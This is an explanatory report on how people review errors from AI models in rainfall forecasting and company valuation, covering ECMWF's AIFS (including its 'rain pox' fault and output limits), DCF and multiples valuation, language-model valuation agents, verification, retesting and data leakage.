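# Human review of AI errors in rainfall forecasting and business valuation

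## What the models predict and how they can be wrong

Rainfall forecasting and business valuation now rely partly on machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. Weather services run these models every day to forecast rain, wind and temperature up to 15 days ahead. In finance, the models estimate what a company is worth, to help buyers, investors and lenders decide how much to pay or lend. In both fields the models sometimes give impossible, inconsistent or badly wrong answers, so people review the output to catch them. The errors a reviewer can catch depend on how the model reaches its answer and whether anyone ever learns the right one.

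### From the current weather to a forecast

A weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's present temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a grid that covers the globe. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes this estimate by blending measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own latest short-range forecast, as it describes in *From observations to forecasts* (2026). Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

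A physics-based model starts from the analysis and uses equations of motion, heat and moisture to compute the future atmosphere. ECMWF runs one called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) on a grid with points 9 km apart.

An AI weather model can start from the same analysis, but instead of solving those equations, it uses a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's version, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The network takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from the present and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the new present and predicts the next six hours. Forty steps produce a 10-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor,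 and sixty steps reach day 15.

AIFS learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics-based model. The network first predicted the weather of 1979 to 2022 six hours at a time, and an algorithm adjusted it to reduce the squared difference between prediction and reanalysis. A shorter second phase used ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2022 and trained the network on its own output for up to 12 steps in a row. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, five times as many as the longest run in training, and an error in an early step carries into every later one. Errors in humidity or wind spread this way, but errors in the rainfall amount do not, because the network calculates rain at each step from its internal representation of the atmosphere and does not feed the amount back in.

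The AI model is also not fully independent of the physics-based one. It learned from data that a physics-based model helped make, and it starts each forecast from an analysis that the IFS helped produce. If the analysis misplaces a storm, both forecasts can begin with the same mistake. ECMWF is testing a prototype that learns and forecasts directly from observations, but its operational AIFS still needs the analysis.

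Several services now run AI models as part of their regular forecasting, all of them next to physics-based models:

- ECMWF has run AIFS Single, which issues one forecast at a time, since 25 February 2025. On 12 May 2026 it introduced version 2 of both AIFS Single and AIFS ENS. The latter produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread shows the uncertainty.
- The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA lists three: a single-forecast model (AIGFS), an ensemble (AIGEFS) and a hybrid ensemble (HGEFS).
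- Germany's weather service put its model AICON into operation on 2 March 2026. DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) describes AICON as a complement to the service's physics-based model, ICON, whose analyses of 15 years of global weather supplied the training data.

FastNet, an AI model from the UK's national weather service, the Met Office, matches the service's physics-based global model on some common accuracy scores but is not yet operational, according to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*.

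### From company accounts to a value

Analysts commonly value a business either from the cash it will generate or from the prices of similar businesses. The cash-based method is the discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF. The analyst forecasts the company's cash flow for several years, usually by projecting its income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. Each year's cash then counts for less the further away and the riskier it is:

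V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + TV/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here V is the value of the business today, C₁ is the cash flow in the first year, C₂ the cash flow in the second, and n is the number of years in the explicit forecast. The discount rate r is the yearly rate of reduction. Analysts usually set it as a weighted average of the returns that shareholders and lenders require, the weighted average cost of capital or WACC. TV is the terminal value, which stands for all the years after the explicit forecast:

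TV = Cₙ₊₁/(r − g)

Cₙ₊₁ is the cash flow in the first year after the explicit forecast, r is again the discount rate, and g is the constant yearly rate at which the analyst assumes cash flow will grow from then on. The formula gives the sum of an infinite series in which each year's discounted cash flow is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. That sum is finite only if r is larger than g.

A valuation can depend heavily on the last term. Suppose a company will generate 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 million dollars over five years, and its cash flow will then grow by 2.5% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, the business is worth about 189 million dollars, and roughly three quarters of that comes from the terminal value. At 8%, it is worth about 225 million, or 19% more. Either rate would look normal in a report. To value each share, the analyst subtracts debt from the value of the business, adds spare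 cash and divides by the number of shares.

Valuation by multiples is quicker. A multiple is a ratio of price to some measure of earnings. The best known is price to earnings (P/E), and another is EV/EBITDA, which divides enterprise value (the value of the whole business, including its debt) by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If similar companies trade at eight times EBITDA and the company being valued has EBITDA of 20 million, the method gives an enterprise value of 160 million. Nearly all the judgment is in choosing which companies count as similar.

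Two kinds of AI system produce valuations. A statistical model learns from companies with known prices how features such as sales, profit margin, growth and industry relate to value, then predicts a value for a new company. Its output may be a single number, with no forecast or discount rate for a reviewer to examine. A language-model agent, which is a text-generating model that can run code and write files over many steps, builds the whole spreadsheet, as a junior analyst would.

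*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such agents on a benchmark called GAUGE. For each of 196 tasks, the agent received three years of a company's audited accounts. It had 30 minutes to produce an eleven-sheet workbook with working formulas, a short investment memo and a file that traced every key assumption to a source. The paper cites figures showing that human experts need 8 to 10 hours for a DCF model alone. The workbook gives a reviewer far more to inspect than a single number would, but it also has far more places for errors.

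### Four kinds of error

Some outputs are obviously impossible. Moldovan and colleagues report that the AIFS version before the first operational one often predicted negative rainfall. The equations in a physics-based model keep such quantities within bounds, but a neural network can exceed those bounds unless its designers build in a constraint. In valuation, the terminal value formula gives an impossible result when the growth rate is above the discount rate. If g in the example above were 9.5% and r 9%, the formula would return about minus 3 billion dollars for a healthy, growing company.

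Other outputs are each possible on their own but contradict one another. Convective rain, which falls from showers and thunderstorms, is part of total rain and so can never exceed it. The same early version of AIFS predicted the two amounts separately, and in many places it predicted more convective rain than total rain. In a company's accounts, assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. A workbook can show a believable figure for each and still break that rule, which means the forecast has created or lost money somewhere. Lu and colleagues found one workbook that passed 96% of their checks but did not balance in any of the five forecast years.

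A hard check, which is a test with a definite right answer, can catch both kinds of error. Software can run these tests on every forecast or workbook with little effort, while a person decides which rules to test and what to do when a test fails.

An output can also pass every such test and still be wrong. In AI weather models, a common cause is smoothing, the blurring of forecast fields, which results from how many of them are trained. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with even odds. A forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other has a squared error of zero if it is right and 800 if it is wrong (20² for the town it missed plus 20² for the false alarm), or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for each town has a squared error of 200 every time. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting 10 mm for each, even though neither town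 will get 10 mm. The Met Office also explains smoothing this way, saying that training rewards a safe average over a precise structure.

The effect appears in real rainfall scores. Moldovan and colleagues compared AIFS forecasts for 2023 with measurements from weather stations in Europe. The early version predicted light rain, below 1 mm a day, too often and rain above 10 mm too rarely. Version 1.1.0 largely corrected the excess of light rain but still predicted heavy rain too rarely. ECMWF has since replaced that version, so the size of the bias may have changed. The bias comes from training on squared error and probably also from using a coarser grid than the IFS's.

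In a valuation, the plausible error is usually in an assumption. A discount rate of 8% is ordinary, and only someone who knows the company's debts, competitors and market can argue that it should have been 9%. All 24 agents that Lu and colleagues tested were worse at this kind of financial judgment than at mechanical construction. Catching a wrong assumption requires a plausibility review, in which an expert judges whether a possible output is also likely to be right.

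The remaining kind of error comes from conditions unlike anything in the training data. A statistical valuation model trained on company sales from years of very low interest rates may keep predicting high prices after rates have risen. A company with a new kind of business may have no real peers, and the model will then price it like the companies with the most similar data.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is for weather forecasting. Gavin (2026) argues in *AI and climate modeling update*, on the website RealClimate, that AI models of the atmosphere depend on learned correlations persisting. When researchers raised ocean temperatures uniformly in a set of these models, the responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable. But that test concerns a changed climate, while a forecast for next week starts from actual ocean conditions. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026)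 ran a test closer to daily forecasting. They found in April, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, that ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat AI models when the weather broke records. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the test covered thousands of record events.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* and *Beyond the record*, both from October 2026, dispute the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. The first paper reports that AI ensembles missed far fewer heat records than the IFS ensemble did, although its results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Physics World notes that Zhang's group tested deterministic models, which issue a single forecast. Smoothing lowers the peaks in a single forecast,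 while an ensemble can keep a few members that show the extreme, so part of the apparent failure to extrapolate in the Zhang group's results may have been smoothing.

Results for record heat also may not carry over to record rain or snow. Moldovan and colleagues offer two cases of extreme precipitation. AIFS indicated the record Gulf Coast snowfall of January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS, though the training data held no clear parallel. A few days later, both models captured the core of an extreme rainstorm in Queensland, where some areas received more than 300 mm in 24 hours. These cases are encouraging, but the model's own developers chose them, and two successes cannot show how often the model misses. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask whether today's conditions resemble the training data, and to compare the output with that of a model that works differently.

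| Kind of error | Rainfall example | Valuation example | Review most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible output | Rainfall below zero | Negative terminal value for a growing company | Hard check on each value |
| Outputs that contradict each other | More convective rain than total rain | Balance sheet that does not balance | Hard check on related values |
| Plausible but wrong output | Heavy rain spread thinly over a wide area | Ordinary-looking discount rate that does not suit the company | Plausibility review by an expert |
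| Failure outside past experience | Storm stronger than any in the training data | Company with no real peers | Comparison with the training data and with a different model, then expert review |

### How soon the right answer arrives

A forecaster who doubts a rain forecast for tomorrow can check it against the rain gauge the day after. A weather service that issues daily forecasts for many stations collects enough results in a year to measure whether a model predicts too much light rain, and whether forecasters' changes to its predictions make them more accurate. Scoring predictions against what later happened is called verification, and weather services do it routinely.

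A rain gauge measures one spot, while AIFS predicts rain for grid cells about 30 km across. A gauge reading may not represent the whole cell, because a thunderstorm can soak one side and leave the other dry. ECMWF has an experimental product for its physics-based ensemble that converts each cell's forecast into the range of amounts a gauge placed at random in the cell might record. Skill at predicting extreme rain is also hard to measure, because an amount that falls at a station once in 50 years gives very few chances to test a model.

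A business valuation can't be checked against a measurement the way a rainfall forecast can be checked against a rain gauge. A private company's value can be observed only if someone buys it, and even then the price reflects how much the buyer wanted it and how well each side bargained. A listed company has a share price every day, but analysts often build a DCF to find out whether that price is too high or too low, so they can't use the price to check the result. Cash flow forecasts can be compared with actual cash flows after a year or more. The discount rate and terminal value can't be checked this way, because nobody observes the discount rate directly and the terminal value extends indefinitely into the future. A reviewer who changes a discount rate from 8% to 9% may never learn whether the change improved the valuation.

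A second expert's valuation can't simply replace the missing measurement either, because competent analysts often reach quite different values for the same company. Lu and colleagues therefore score some of an agent's assumptions against the range that professionals use. A working analyst might have chosen a discount rate inside that range, but it could still be wrong for the company.

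## Approving a model and testing it again when its inputs change

A weather service can test a new model on past weather before any forecaster relies on it, because it knows how much rain fell. A firm with a new valuation model can follow much of the same procedure, but it has fewer known values to test against. In both fields, a good test result is reliable only while the inputs stay similar to those in the test. ECMWF had this problem in 2025, when its new AI model forecast rain day after day under clear skies.

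### Tests before a model goes into use

*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes how ECMWF chose the first operational version of AIFS Single. Developers trained trial networks with different designs on a coarse grid, with points roughly 100 km apart. They retrained the most promising designs at about 30 km, tested them more rigorously and picked a final candidate. The coarse stage saves computing time but can miss a fault that appears only at single points of the finer grid.

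The rigorous stage needs data that was not used in training. AIFS was trained on weather data up to the end of 2022, so Moldovan and colleagues tested version 1.1.0 on 2023. They ran two forecasts for every day of that year and scored them against analyses and measurements from weather stations and weather balloons. They also scored the previous AIFS and the IFS on the same days. For daily rain, the new version was about a day ahead of both, so its four-day forecast was roughly as good as their three-day forecasts.

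To find the source of that gain, the team retrained the network without the limits that keep its predicted rainfall from going below zero. The rain score fell back to about the old level, so the limits explained most of the improvement. Testing every change this way would have taken too much computing, so the team did not isolate the effects of some, including the addition of soil moisture.

A model should also beat forecasts that take no skill to make, such as persistence, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is, and climatology, which uses the normal weather for the place and season. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with forecasts from the older, fixed version of the IFS used to produce ERA5, the reanalysis that AIFS learned from. Because that version stays the same, changes in its scores mainly show how predictable the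 weather was. When the IFS's rain score began to drop in 2022, the fixed version's score dropped too, and the team attributed the decline to the weather.

The existing method can change during a test. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the IFS ensemble over Africa for 2020 to 2025. In June 2023 ECMWF reduced the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 to 9 km, and later upgrades changed how it calculates rain. Anyone claiming that an AI model beats the IFS therefore needs to name the IFS version.

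For a valuation model, the simple baseline could be the median multiple of similar companies, and the existing method is valuation by the firm's own analysts. If the model can't predict sale prices better than the median multiple does, the firm has little reason to use it.

Average scores can hide large differences between places. In the test by Nath and colleagues, the AI models were about 5% better than the IFS at the median location in Africa, but the IFS did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid represents the mountains more accurately. A weather service in such an area could choose the wrong model if it looked only at the figure for the continent.

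Some scores improve when a forecast becomes less useful. In *Webinar 2*, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) warned forecasters that smoother forecast fields do better on one common accuracy score. Predicting too little can also reduce the average error for quantities that cannot go below zero, such as rain and wind speed. They advised forecasters to check results for separate categories of weather and how much detail the forecast keeps.

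Individual cases can show model behavior that averages hide, provided they include ordinary days as well as dramatic ones. The Gulf Coast snowfall and the Queensland rainstorm could not show how AIFS behaves in a quiet, dry week.

ECMWF also publishes the faults it knows about. Its *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* includes traces of rain over the Sahara on days when rain looks impossible, and occasional rain without cloud. It also reports that in a test from February 2025, convective rain made up 47% of all rain in AIFS and 56% in the IFS, and that the true share is hard to establish. ECMWF greys out old entries instead of deleting them, because people who study archived forecasts still need them. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* covers the ensemble, which can develop false patterns under high ground such as the Andes after about day 10.

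Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, reports that ECMWF's evaluation team keeps searching for "strange behaviours" in AIFS and documents them as it does for the IFS. Developers can often correct a physics-based model such as the IFS by changing the equation at fault, but a neural network such as AIFS usually needs retraining, which may alter its other forecasts. A valuation firm could keep a similar list of its model's known errors for reviewers. If the firm knows that its model undervalues companies that own their buildings, a reviewer can look for that error first.

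### The rain pox

AIFS Single 1.0 went live on 25 February 2025. It was the first version of AIFS to take in and predict soil moisture, which matters for forecasting drought. It did well at first, but then its forecasts began to show patches of rain far from any real weather system, a fault Pinnington calls "rain pox".

The model predicted rain day after day at certain grid points under high pressure and cloudless skies. The false rain was commonly 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF. It always seemed to affect the same places, including a site in the Fens, an area of flat farmland in eastern England, and another in southern Mongolia. These points did not produce false rain in every forecast, and in a 15-day run it could come at the start, in the middle, at the end or throughout. When real rain fell, the false rain seemed to add to it and was much harder to detect.

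The fault had two causes. The network had learned a false link from soil moisture to rain. Rain wets the soil, and wet soil returns some moisture to the air, so wet soil and rain often occur together in the training data. A network can then treat wet soil as a sign that rain is coming, even when the atmosphere is dry and settled. ECMWF traced the link to too much emphasis on soil moisture in training.

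The other cause was a change in the data. Pinnington reports that a new IFS version changed the soil moisture in the analysis from which AIFS starts its forecasts. The new version was most likely Cycle 49r1, which included a revised land surface. Haiden and colleagues date it to 12 November 2024, about three months before AIFS went live. Because the change came after the 2023 test year, tests on that year could not show how AIFS would respond to the new soil data.

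ECMWF repaired both the data and the model. It made an emergency fix to soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 but did not announce it until July, when it apologised for the delay (ECMWF, 2025). The announcement does not mention AIFS, but the fix is consistent with Pinnington's account that the remedy included correcting the IFS's starting data.

The developers also retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture. Training minimises a total error, which in simplified form is

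E = w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + … + wₖeₖ²

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors in each predicted quantity, such as temperature, wind or soil moisture. The number of quantities is k, and each w is the weight of that quantity. The new version cut the weight for soil moisture by a factor of 100. A soil-moisture error that used to add 1 to the total now added 0.01, so fitting soil moisture closely reduced the total much less than before. According to Pinnington, this makes the network more likely to learn the dominant relationship, in which rain wets the soil.

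Moldovan and colleagues give further reasons for the low weight. Soil moisture in the reanalysis has limited accuracy, and it differs from soil moisture in the operational analyses used in the second phase of training. The network was therefore trained on two inconsistent sets of soil data even before the new cycle changed them again.

The retrained model no longer produced the false rain. ECMWF describes its overall skill as equivalent to the previous model's, while Pinnington reports small improvements. Correcting the soil data alone might also have stopped the false rain, but the false link would have stayed in the network, and another change in soil moisture could have caused false rain again.

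ECMWF's notice and its paper give different dates for the new version because it was launched twice. ECMWF (2025) announced that version 1.1 had gone live on 31 July 2025. It withdrew the version the next day because of a fault in the descriptive labels of the data files, according to a later ECMWF notice. That notice set the relaunch for 27 August, the release date in the paper by Moldovan and colleagues. The earlier, faulty version was therefore in use for six months, apart from about a day. Training a new version takes only about three days, so most of the delay must have come from other work, such as finding the cause and testing the repair.

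In its notices, known-issues page and paper, ECMWF has not named the person or team who first noticed the false rain. Its evaluation team, whose job includes looking for odd behaviour, may have found it. A user may also have reported it, because ECMWF asks users to report problems through its support portal. The ECMWF forum thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* shows that users do find faults the developers miss. After the May 2026 upgrade, a user reported an unintended change in the longitudes of AIFS data, and ECMWF corrected it within about a day.

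Whoever found the false rain probably saw it on a map. The rain built up at the same points over several days, so maps of total rainfall looked spotty. The fault was hard to see in the average scores. The AIFS grid has more than 500,000 points. Suppose 100 of them each had 2 mm of false rain on a given day. The mean squared error over the whole grid would rise by 100 × 2²/500,000, or 0.0008 mm². If the typical error were 3 mm, giving a mean squared error of 9 mm², the increase would be less than 0.01%. Even 25 mm at all 100 points would add only 1.4%. If no rain gauge stands near a bad point, the fault can be entirely absent from scores based on gauges.

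Rain scores improved during this period, although the false rain continued until August. Plumridge and Haiden told forecasters in November 2025 that the AIFS version in use since March had brought better precipitation forecasts. The scores could improve despite the false rain because the new version forecast rain better almost everywhere and badly at a few points. The limits on the network's output rule out negative rain, but they could not prevent the false rain because 2 mm is a possible amount.

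Because the false rain kept returning to the same places, a map of the average error at each point over several weeks would have shown it clearly, while an average over all points hides it. A valuation firm can similarly calculate its model's average error separately for each industry and size of company.

### Leaks between the test and the training data

A test can also mislead when information from the test cases has reached the model during training. This is called data leakage, and it makes the model's test score better than its performance on new cases.

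In weather forecasting, leakage often comes from an overlap between test years and training years. The African rainfall comparison used forecasts from 2020 onwards, but developers had fine-tuned the operational versions of the AI models on data from 2016 to 2022. Nath and colleagues knowingly accepted some leakage to get a larger sample, which is understandable because heavy rain is rare and a short test contains few cases of it. Still, a median advantage of 5% is small enough for the overlap to explain part of it. Separate scores for 2024 and 2025, which lie outside the fine-tuning period, would show whether the advantage remains.

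Leakage can occur even when no day appears in both the training and test sets. If developers set aside random days for the test, the model may train on Monday and Wednesday of a storm and then be tested on Tuesday, when the weather was much like both. Setting aside whole years largely avoids this. A similar problem arises when a valuation model trains on a company's accounts for one year and is tested on the same company the next year. Companies also correct their accounts later, so a fair test has to use the figures that investors had at the time.

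Choosing between candidate models can also leak information. If developers pick the candidate with the best score for 2023, part of its lead may be luck. A trial on new weather gives a less biased result. An early version of AIFS ran four times a day from October 2023 until the first operational version replaced it about 16 months later, and each day brought weather that no developer could have used in training.

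Language models make leakage much harder to avoid in valuation. Suppose an analyst gives a current model a company's accounts for 2019 and asks what the company was worth at the end of that year. The model's training data probably covers the pandemic that followed, and perhaps the company's later losses or success. Its forecasts of later cash flows may be accurate because the actual results were in that data. Removing the company's name may not prevent this if the model can identify the business from its figures.

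Researchers call this look-ahead bias. One remedy is a point-in-time model, which is trained only on text published up to a given date. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with a cutoff at the end of the year. They also filtered the examples used to train the models to follow instructions, because those could mention later events. An analyst could use the 2016 model to forecast a company's cash flow and compare the forecast with the accounts for 2017 to 2021, which were published after the model's cutoff.

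Using a date limit to remove look-ahead bias weakens the model. Kelly and colleagues argue that the loss in performance is very small, and on a test of everyday physical reasoning their largest model scored 78.9%, against 80.0% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size with no date limit. Across seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, however, their model averaged 58.1% and Gemma-3-4B averaged 69.2%. On a test of following precise instructions, their model averaged only 31.3%. A model at that level is unlikely to build a usable valuation workbook.

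Their financial test also differed from a valuation, because they used the models to predict stock returns from news. The resulting portfolios performed similarly to those from models that had seen later text. This suggests that news can help predict returns without look-ahead, but it doesn't show that a point-in-time model can value a company.

The cleanest way for a firm to test the larger models behind today's valuation agents is to store the agents' cash flow forecasts now and compare them with the accounts that companies publish over the next few years. This tests the cash flow forecasts but not the discount rate or terminal value.

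### Events that call for a new test

The rain pox shows why a change in an upstream system should prompt a new test even when the model itself has not changed. The safest method is to run the model on the old and new inputs for the same dates and map the differences point by point. ECMWF told users that IFS Cycle 50r1 would change the starting data for both the IFS and AIFS. According to ECMWF (2026), the cycle and version 2 of AIFS both went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF updated its known-issues pages to match.

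An input can also keep its name while its meaning changes. Cycle 50r1 changed what "convective precipitation" meant by moving a share of rain and snow, ordinarily 40%, from the part of the IFS that handles convection to the part that handles large-scale weather. ECMWF then had to recalibrate its experimental product for estimating rain at a single gauge, because the product relied heavily on the ratio of convective to total rain. The old version sorted forecasts into about 400 weather types. The new one uses about 1,400, each based on at least about 2,000 past cases instead of 200.

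Company accounts can change in the same way. In 2019, new international accounting rules moved most rent out of operating costs and into depreciation and interest. EBITDA rose at companies that rent shops or aircraft, although their businesses had not changed. A valuation model trained on earlier accounts could treat the rise as higher earnings and overvalue those companies.

Several other events should also lead to a new test:

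- Developers retrain the model, or a supplier replaces the language model behind a valuation agent. The new version needs the full set of tests, because a repair to one fault can introduce another.
- The firm or weather service starts using the model in a new region or industry. Nath and colleagues point out that the reanalysis behind most AI weather models has known errors in African rainfall, so good global scores cannot replace a local test.
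- Conditions move outside the range of the training data, as in the sudden turn in prices that caught out Zillow Offers, a US home-buying business.
- A long time passes without retraining. Haiden and colleagues found that AI models led the IFS by about a third of a day in forecasts of the upper atmosphere, but that this lead tends to shrink as the IFS improves unless developers retrain the AI models on recent analyses.
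- Users or reviewers keep reporting the same error. In 2025 a user in one of ECMWF's member states reported forecasts with too much rain. The investigation helped to show that the IFS tends to predict too much rain when the air near the ground is dry, and ECMWF added a measure of that dryness to its gauge product.

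## Checking a rainfall forecast for impossible values

Each new forecast needs its own checks because even a well-tested model can produce a bad one. A single 15-day AIFS run contains more than 30 million rainfall values (60 time steps at more than 500,000 grid points), and ECMWF starts a new run every six hours, so software has to do most of the checking.

### Rules for a rainfall field

Five checks cover the impossible and inconsistent rainfall that forecasters have seen in AI weather models:

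- Rainfall is never below zero, because it is an amount of water that reaches the ground.
- Convective rain is never more than total rain, because it is part of the total.
- Rain needs cloud. If a forecast has rain under a clear sky, either the rain or the cloud is wrong.
- Deserts do not get drizzle every day, because the air there is usually too dry. The false traces that ECMWF reports over the Sahara are small, below about 0.1 mm in six hours.
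- Weather patterns late in a forecast should not simply trace the mountains below them. The false patterns that ECMWF found in its AI ensemble show most clearly in sea-level pressure and in the temperature at 1000 hPa, a pressure level that lies below ground in the Andes. ECMWF does not list false rain among the effects, but the network calculates rain from the same internal state, so a reviewer has reason to doubt the rain there too.

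Only the first two are hard checks in the full sense, and software can run them at every point. Even the check for negative rain needs a small tolerance, or it will flag rounding errors. ECMWF occasionally gets reports of negative rainfall from its physics-based model because the files store rain as a rounded running total from the start of the forecast. If the stored total is 5.02 mm at hour 24 and 5.01 mm at hour 30, subtracting the first from the second gives −0.01 mm for a dry period.

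Software can also list the points where the forecast has rain but no cloud, but a person has to judge whether each one is an error. The forecast gives rain as a six-hour total and cloud at a single moment, so a shower may have passed and left a clear sky by then.

Desert drizzle is easiest to see on a map of total rain over many days. A value of 0.05 mm in six hours looks harmless, but repeated for ten days it adds up to 2 mm across a region that should have stayed dry. Software can compare such totals with the normal rainfall for the season and flag the excess. A forecaster then decides whether a real storm could explain it. Finding artefacts under mountains depends most on a person looking at a map, because the clue is the shape of the pattern, and every individual value may be possible.

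Convective rain can't exceed total rain, and checking for that is more dependable than checking whether the convective share is typical. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) reports that high convective shares became much rarer in the IFS when ECMWF moved part of the rain from one category to the other in May 2026. A check based on the old shares would now flag the wrong forecasts. Version 2 of AIFS was trained on data from both before and after the change, so its convective rain may mix the two definitions.

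### Why a neural network breaks them

A physics-based model calculates rain from the water in the air. Vapour condenses into cloud, some of the cloud water turns into rain, and the model removes that rain from the air. As a result, the model rarely produces rain without cloud. The IFS also calculates convective and large-scale rain separately and adds them to get the total, so the convective part can't be larger than the total.

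A neural network has no such steps unless its designers build them in. It calculates each quantity separately, and training only brings each one closer to its own target. The training error includes terms for total rain and convective rain, but no term for a contradiction between them. Both terms also have small weights. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) lists a weight of 0.025 for total rain and 0.0025 for convective rain, compared with 1 for air temperature near the ground. A forecast of −0.2 mm at a dry point therefore adds almost nothing to the total error, although any forecaster would see at once that it is impossible.

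### ECMWF's limits on the output

ECMWF could have added a penalty to the training error for every impossible value. That would have made such values rarer without ruling them out. Moldovan and colleagues instead added a final layer to the network that makes some of them impossible. For total rain, the layer applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The function max(0, x), where x is the network's raw output, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A raw total of −0.2 mm at a grid point becomes a forecast of 0 mm, while a raw total of 3 mm stays at 3 mm.

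Developers usually rescale each quantity before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. If average rainfall were 0.5 mm, subtracting it would make a rescaled value of zero mean 0.5 mm of rain, and the ReLU would then raise any lower forecast to 0.5 mm. ECMWF therefore only divides rainfall by its standard deviation, so that zero still means no rain.

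Convective rain needs a limit at both ends. The earlier AIFS could forecast 4 mm of it and 3 mm of total rain at the same point, which would leave −1 mm for all other rain. The newer version predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total:

convective rain = F × total rain

A second function limits the network's raw output for convective rain to the range from 0 to 1, and F is the result. When the total is 3 mm, a raw output of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 mm, of convective rain. A raw output of 1.3 becomes 1, which gives the full 3 mm. At the dry point, the total is zero, so convective rain is zero whatever the value of F.

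The formula ensures that the two amounts agree, but both can still be wrong. If 4 mm of convective rain actually fell, the 3 mm total was wrong, and the formula leaves it unchanged.

ECMWF also predicts snowfall as a fraction of total precipitation and limits predicted cloud cover in a similar way. None of these limits connects rain to cloud, so AIFS can still predict rain from a clear sky. In May 2026 ECMWF extended the limits to its AI ensemble, which began to predict convective rain in the same upgrade (ECMWF, *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2*, 2026). Clare, Hahner and colleagues write in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the change reduces the false traces of rain that the first version of the ensemble sometimes produced.

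### Why the limits also improved the forecasts

In the retraining test described earlier, most of the gain in rainfall skill disappeared without the limits. That test changed only the limit on total rain, and the two networks had the same training data and settings. Moldovan and colleagues compared them for June to August 2023 using a score that sorts each day's rain at a station into dry, light or heavy.

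The limit improved the score by changing how the network trained. Any negative output now counts as a perfect dry forecast, whereas without the limit the network has to output exactly zero at every dry point and will usually land slightly above or below it. Removing a few negative values would not by itself improve such a score much, since a forecast of −0.2 mm already counts as dry.

Moldovan and colleagues explain the problem through the correction that training applies to each output. For squared error, its size and direction come from

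gradient = 2 × (forecast − observed)

Training raises the forecast when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Suppose the network predicts −0.2 mm at a point that stays dry. The gradient is 2 × (−0.2 − 0), or −0.4. If it predicts 0.25 mm where 0.45 mm falls, the gradient is 2 × (0.25 − 0.45), which is also −0.4. Training therefore pushes both forecasts up equally hard, even though the first correctly indicated no rain and the second was too low.

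Squared error also pushes forecasts towards the average observed rainfall. Near the boundary between wet and dry, observed rain is either zero or slightly positive, so the average is above zero. The net push is therefore upwards, and many dry points end up with a forecast of a little drizzle. The ReLU removes this push at dry points with a negative raw output, because it changes the output to a correct forecast of zero before the training error is calculated.

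In a five-day forecast started on 1 June 2023, the network without the limit gave zero or negative rain at about 10% of grid points, compared with about 30% for the network with it. Light rain, up to 0.5 mm in six hours, covered about 60% of points without the limit and 40% with it. The network without the limit therefore predicted drizzle instead of dry weather at about 20% of points. These figures come from a single forecast, but the station scores for 2023 show the same excess of light rain in the older AIFS.

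### Clipping after the forecast

A simpler repair, called clipping, is to leave the network unchanged and set negative values to zero in the finished forecast. ECMWF did this with the AIFS version that preceded the first operational one. In the June 2023 example, clipping would have set the 10% of points that were dry or negative to exactly zero. It would not have removed the extra drizzle, because 0.1 mm is a possible amount of rain.

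Clipping can also make the forecast too wet. If two dry points have forecasts of −0.2 and 0.2 mm, their average is zero, which is correct. After clipping, the forecasts are 0 and 0.2 mm, and the average rises to 0.1 mm. An anonymous referee raised this problem in February 2026 while reviewing *AIFS 1.1.0* (2025), the preprint of the ECMWF paper.

The same referee doubted that the limits had to be part of the training. Forecasters could take the older AIFS and set every total below 0.1 mm a day to zero, which would remove much of the drizzle as well as the negative values. The referee also thought a correction after the forecast might achieve the same gain in skill, because the gain was roughly the same at every lead time. The retraining test can't show whether this is right, because it compared the limit with no limit and not with a threshold. However, a threshold deletes real drizzle along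 with the false kind.

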